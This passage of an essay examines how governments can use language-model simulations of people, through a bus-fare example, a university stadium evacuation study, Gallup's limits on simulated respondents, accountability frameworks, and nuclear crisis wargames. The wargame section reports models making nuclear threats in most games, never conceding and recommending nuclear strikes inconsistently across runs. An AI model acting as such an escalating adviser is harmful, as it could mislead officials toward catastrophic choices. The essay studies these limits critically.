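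There is no agreed way to check whether a new aim is a good one. Suppose the system proposes that the city judge its buses by how many lonely people they bring into town instead of by passenger numbers. This might be an excellent idea, and a model could well come up with it. But the proposal would score badly if the city judged it by how well it matched past decisions. Counting the lonely people the buses carried would give it a good score, but the city would use that measure only if it had already accepted the new aim.

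The same applies to the Swiss vote. A system told in 1959 to raise turnout among existing voters might have invented a better postal ballot. But skill at raising turnout would not have helped it decide whether women should be allowed to vote, because that was a different question.

Adaptive preferences can still favour change, because people may form new aims when more becomes possible. A council may never have considered evening buses for the suburbs because they cost too much. If an AI system finds a way to run them for a third of the price, residents may start to see evenings out as something the city should make possible.

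### Governments repeat the past too

Human institutions can be at least as slow to change as the models in these simulations. In 1918 members of the Swiss parliament proposed women's suffrage in two motions. The government did not act on them, or on the 1929 petition that parliament passed on to it. Even after 1971 some cantons did not let women vote on cantonal matters. According to *Right of women to vote and participate in elections 1971*, by the Federal Commission for Women's Issues, the last canton to give women equal political rights was Appenzell Innerrhoden, in 1990. Its male voters had refused again that year, but the Federal Court overruled them.

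Some political systems slow change deliberately. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to change its constitution, which guards against passing moods but also holds back reforms people might later welcome. A model that delays change might have both effects, but nobody would have debated the length of the delay or written it into law.

The Swiss Federal Archives, in *Women's suffrage in Switzerland*, attribute the change between the two referendums to women's persistence, a more liberal society and pressure from abroad. In the 1950s, before the first referendum, the government wanted to make civil protection service compulsory for women. Women's organisations objected to new duties without a vote, which put the plan at risk, and in 1957 the government proposed women's suffrage. In 1968 it considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting the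 part about women's political rights. After mass protests, it arranged the second referendum. A model of the 1959 electorate would have included none of the women who protested.

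## What part should simulations play in a government decision?

The harm a simulation's errors do depends on what the government uses it for. A model of the 1959 Swiss electorate could have helped the government decide how many ballot papers to print, but not who should be allowed to vote.

### Four uses for a bus-fare simulation

The city could use its simulation of the fare rise to look for problems its planners overlooked, compare options, forecast effects, or replace a public consultation.

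Simulations need the least accuracy when planners use them to look for overlooked problems. Suppose a simulated mother of three complains that a trip into town would now cost her family 10 euros, more than a taxi. A planner can check taxi fares and child discounts, and if the complaint is mistaken, the city has lost an hour of the planner's time. The greater danger is that the simulation misses a problem and the planners assume there isn't one.

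A simulation used to compare options has to rank them correctly, even if its exact figures are wrong. Suppose it predicts that a fare of 2.50 euros at all hours would lose 10,000 trips a week, while a fare of 3 euros at peak hours only would lose 6,000. If the true losses are twice as large for both, the peak fare still loses fewer trips. But the simulation might leave out the many commuters who can work from home to avoid the peak fare. If that fare actually lost 25,000 trips, a city that relied on the simulation would have chosen the worse plan.

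A comparison can also rank options by the wrong thing. When Barnett and colleagues searched for measures against political manipulation, they matched their language model's scores to ordinary people's ratings. The scores therefore estimate how much harm people think a measure would prevent, rather than how much it would actually prevent. The researchers offer the resulting packages of measures as a starting point for deliberation.

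A simulation can be too inaccurate for writing a budget but good enough to show that a higher fare raises money. If it predicts 190,000 trips a week at the new fare, the city will budget for weekly revenue of 475,000 euros. If residents make only 170,000 trips, the city will receive 425,000 euros a week and be 2.6 million euros short over a year. The higher fare would still bring in more than the present 400,000 euros a week, as it would with any fall in trips of less than 20%.

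Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not be enough to replace public consultation. Morris and colleagues call simulated samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". A consultation also brings in facts that nobody at city hall knew, for example that the last bus leaves the hospital five minutes before visiting hours end. It also gives people who would lose out a chance to object before the council decides.

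If such a simulation is wrong, the people it misrepresents may find out only when the fare goes up. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives the example of a government that misjudges how rural voters will react to a climate policy and faces a backlash. The project tests whether models can predict the full spread of a group's opinions, including minority views. But eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that such a test cannot settle whether a government should use simulated opinion at all. The article warns that simulations could displace slower kinds of consultation when budgets are tight, and argues that they must never replace public input required by law.

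### A simulated graduation

Officials at one American university changed their emergency plans after working with a simulation. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the project, which ran from May 2024 to August 2025 and mainly involved five members of the emergency planning team.

The researchers began with 100 simulated students who received a lockdown announcement and passed on messages about it. The officials doubted that this would be useful because much of the conversation in a real emergency is private, so nobody could check whether the simulated rumours spread realistically. The researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch the crowd themselves.

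In an early version with 500 students, everyone moved at the same speed. An official immediately asked about people with disabilities who would need a ramp. In a version with 3,000 people, students heading for distant exits collided, and crowds got stuck long before they reached the exits. The team used recordings of this version to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

The researchers then watched the real event. More than half of those attending were family or friends, and the worst congestion came when graduates went to find them. The final simulation therefore had about 13,000 people, including relatives and volunteers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated their decisions and speech, while hand-written rules controlled their movement around the stadium. An official said the simulated stadium emptied in 20 minutes, as the real one normally does. After that, the team was willing to use the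 simulation to explore a storm and a bomb threat.

In the simulation, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23%. The university began a feasibility review of the exit instead of relying on that figure. The team now trains volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects one part of the stadium, and it now has separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

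No emergency occurred during the project, and the researchers did not test whether the changes make anyone safer. A crowd calmly leaving a graduation is also weak evidence of how it would react to a bomb threat. But the two adopted changes were cheap, and experienced officials could judge for themselves whether they made sense. The team also dropped a proposed exit behind the stage because it performed worse than the northwest one in the simulation, and the university may never find out if that result was wrong.

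### Exploring instead of predicting

The officials mostly used the simulation to think through what might happen. Chen (2026) argues in *Human-Simulation Interaction* that policymakers should generally use simulations this way. People tend to treat a language-model simulation like a chatbot, describing a policy, reading the answer and asking whether it is right. For many policies, nobody can know in advance whether the answer is right, so a more accurate model would not be enough to earn people's trust.

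Chen's alternative comes from older agent-based simulations, whose users could easily change the rules and run many versions. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated households have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, yet they end up in largely separate neighbourhoods. The model showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it did not predict what any real city would look like.

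The city could explore its fare rise in the same way. Suppose it runs 500 versions of the simulation with different parking charges, bus speeds and fuel prices, and parking is cheap in nearly all the versions where trips fall by more than 20%. The city then knows to look at parking charges before raising the fare, even though it cannot tell which version is closest to the truth.

Simulations used for exploration still need to be accurate. All 500 versions could share the same language model's mistakes, and the large number of runs would make the result look more reliable than it is. Chen accepts that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

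The polling company Gallup has set limits on its use of simulations. Starting in autumn 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 members of its American survey panel and worked with a company called Simile to build simulated respondents from their answers. According to Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates or in place of real people in its tracking surveys, and it will never present them as human answers. It sees a use for them in testing draft questions and refining ideas before a real survey. It is also studying how quickly simulated respondents go out of date.

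Gallup has a commercial interest in both protecting real polling and promoting its new product, but the limits it sets would suit a city well. Planners could test a questionnaire on simulated residents, then send the improved version to real ones.

### Three preconditions

An accurate simulation can also help people do harm. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a model of how immigrants behave. One government could use it to learn which services would help immigrants get jobs, housing and healthcare, while another could use it to predict how they would respond to immigration raids and plan deportations accordingly. A simulation of a large event has the same problem, since a map of where 13,000 people get stuck would help an attacker as well as a safety officer.

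Luo and colleagues want governments to meet three conditions before a simulation informs an important decision. One is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Suppose 5% of passengers dodge the fare in each of two equally large districts, but inspectors check 2,000 passengers in the poorer district and 1,000 in the richer one. They will catch about 100 people in the poorer district and 50 in the richer. A model trained on the number of fines would make residents of the poorer district look twice as likely to dodge fares, and testing it against more fines from the same uneven checks would seem to confirm this. Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to check such models against what the communities report, and to state what the models leave out.

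They also want the people being simulated to do more than comment on a finished simulation. Before anyone builds the model, residents would help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes to measure. Later they would receive the results in plain language and could formally dispute the conclusions officials drew.

The remaining condition is accountability. The official record would name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it would not be allowed to control the validation, and people affected by the decision could challenge the simulation's use. Developers would publish reports on how they built each simulation and how governments had used it.

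These conditions would do more to prevent careless harm than deliberate harm. A government planning mass deportations would be unlikely to invite immigrants to help improve its model. Participation could even increase the danger, because immigrants who helped one government improve the model would also make it more useful to a hostile successor. A model like this also needs legal limits on who may use it and for what, and sometimes the safest choice is not to build it.

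### Would the conditions block useful work?

Critics could object that these conditions would stop useful projects, and that finance ministries run tax models without consulting the households they model. For example, Li and colleagues designed the graduation simulation with officials, not with the students and relatives it represented, and the researchers and officials validated it themselves. Under a strict reading of the conditions, the university should not have used it to change its procedures.

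That would have been a loss, but the team could have met the conditions with little extra work. It could have invited a few students, parents and wheelchair users to an early demonstration, and one of them might have noticed the missing ramps before an official did. A colleague from another university could have checked the final version.

The complaint about older models is partly right, because a tax model can also leave people out or rest on a disputed value judgement, and its results can affect millions of households. Language models need more thorough checks because their behaviour is harder to inspect than a tax model's rules, but older models still need scrutiny.

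*The AQuA Book* (2025), from Britain's Government Analysis Function, sets out how officials should check every kind of analysis, from spreadsheets to AI. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks each analysis. The amount of checking depends on the risks, including how new the method is and how much it affects the public. Analysts log who made each assumption, when and why, and who approved it. They can also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model.

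| | Luo and colleagues | The AQuA Book |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Large simulations using language models | All government analysis |
| Independent checks | Whoever commissions the simulation cannot control its validation | The assurer cannot be the analyst, but can work in the same department |
| People being simulated | Help to design, test and interpret it | No required role |
| Public information | A report on each simulation and its uses | A list of the most important models, at least once a year |

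Departments can leave a model off the public list for reasons such as national security, a policy still in development, or a risk that people would change their behaviour if they knew about it. A model for planning immigration raids could be left off for all three reasons, so the public might never learn about it, even though it is among the models that most need public scrutiny.

Official checks do not catch every mistake either. The Department for Education made an error in the formula allocations for English schools' 2024–25 funding, and its quality checks missed it. The department then published an independent review of what went wrong.

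The best approach combines the AQuA Book's sliding scale with the participation that Luo and colleagues want. A simulation that tests a leaflet's wording needs little more than a colleague's check. One that helps decide who loses a benefit should meet all three conditions, whether it uses a language model or a spreadsheet.

### Simulated wars

Crisis simulations are a hard case because people can rarely check their forecasts. Nuclear powers have seldom confronted each other directly, and a successful warning prevents the event it predicts. Li and colleagues list national security strategy among the fields that often lack routine events, such as graduations, for testing a simulation.

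Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear threats or shows of nuclear force in 95% of the games. The models could give ground in eight ways, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline by escalating sharply. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. Payne thinks such simulations can help strategists, but only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

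*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Even a close match would have been weak evidence about a real crisis, because the models were compared with students rather than heads of government.

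A model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying details such as which country the model was advising. Every version of a question was asked five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An adviser who runs a model only once could therefore bring the minister a recommendation for a nuclear threat that most runs would not produce.

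The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, but Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or expert choices to compare it with. The answers also depended on which options the models were given. When the researchers let models reject every option in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead.

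*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames escalate more because they hide the human costs of war. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, warns that a government using only one company's models would get the same geopolitical assumptions in all its advice.

Defenders can reply that governments have long run wargames with human players, which cannot forecast wars reliably either. Those games are useful because they help officers notice possibilities they had missed. A simulation could also do this, for example by showing that a rival might mistake a naval exercise for an attack. Officers could then check whether they have a reliable way to warn the rival beforehand. But a ministry should not use these models to choose between a threat and a concession, because the answer may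 change from one run to the next and the models in Payne's games never conceded anything.

### A decision record for the fare rise

The city can test its fare simulation far more easily than a defence ministry can test a simulated war, but it should still write down how it used the results. Suppose it needs another 50,000 euros a week for its buses. At a fare of 2.50, residents would have to make at least 180,000 trips a week, 10% fewer than now. The record might look like this:

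| Entry | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the single fare rise from 2 euros to 2.50 on 1 March, to raise another 50,000 euros a week? |
| Use of the simulation | To find problems and compare options. We held public meetings and surveyed real residents separately. |
| Assumptions | Parking charges and timetables stay the same. Car ownership matches last year's household survey. The head of transport planning approved both assumptions on 10 January. |
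| Alternatives | Cut evening buses; charge 3 euros at peak hours only; raise parking charges, which a resident suggested and we did not simulate. |
| Forecast | 190,000 trips a week, with a range of 170,000 to 196,000 across 40 versions. |
| Validation | An auditor from outside the transport department tested the simulation on the last fare rise. It predicted a 6% fall in trips, and the real fall was 4%. Nobody has tested it on residents without cars. |
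| Dissent | The head of social services thinks it underestimates the harm to pensioners who take the bus to hospital, and wants those trips to be free. The council has asked for a count of them by 1 April. |
| Responsible person | The councillor for transport, who signs the record by name. |
| Review date | 1 September. The fare returns to 2 euros unless the council votes to keep the increase. |

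The forecast range extends above and below 180,000 trips, so the council cannot tell from the simulation whether the fare rise will raise enough money. At 170,000 trips, the city would gain only 25,000 euros a week. The simulation has also been validated against only one fare rise, and the language model's training data may have included the outcome.

The council could reasonably go ahead anyway, because a fare rise is fairly easy to reverse. British guidance on evaluating policies now includes an annex on this kind of "test and learn" approach, in which officials adjust a measure as evidence comes in, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book*. The council should want much stronger evidence before voting for a closure that meant selling the bus depot.

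The record should also state in advance what would count as failure. The council might decide to drop the increase if trips fall by over 10 percentage points more than in a neighbouring city that kept its old fare. If it waits until September to choose a figure, supporters of the increase can pick one high enough that the result doesn't count as failure.
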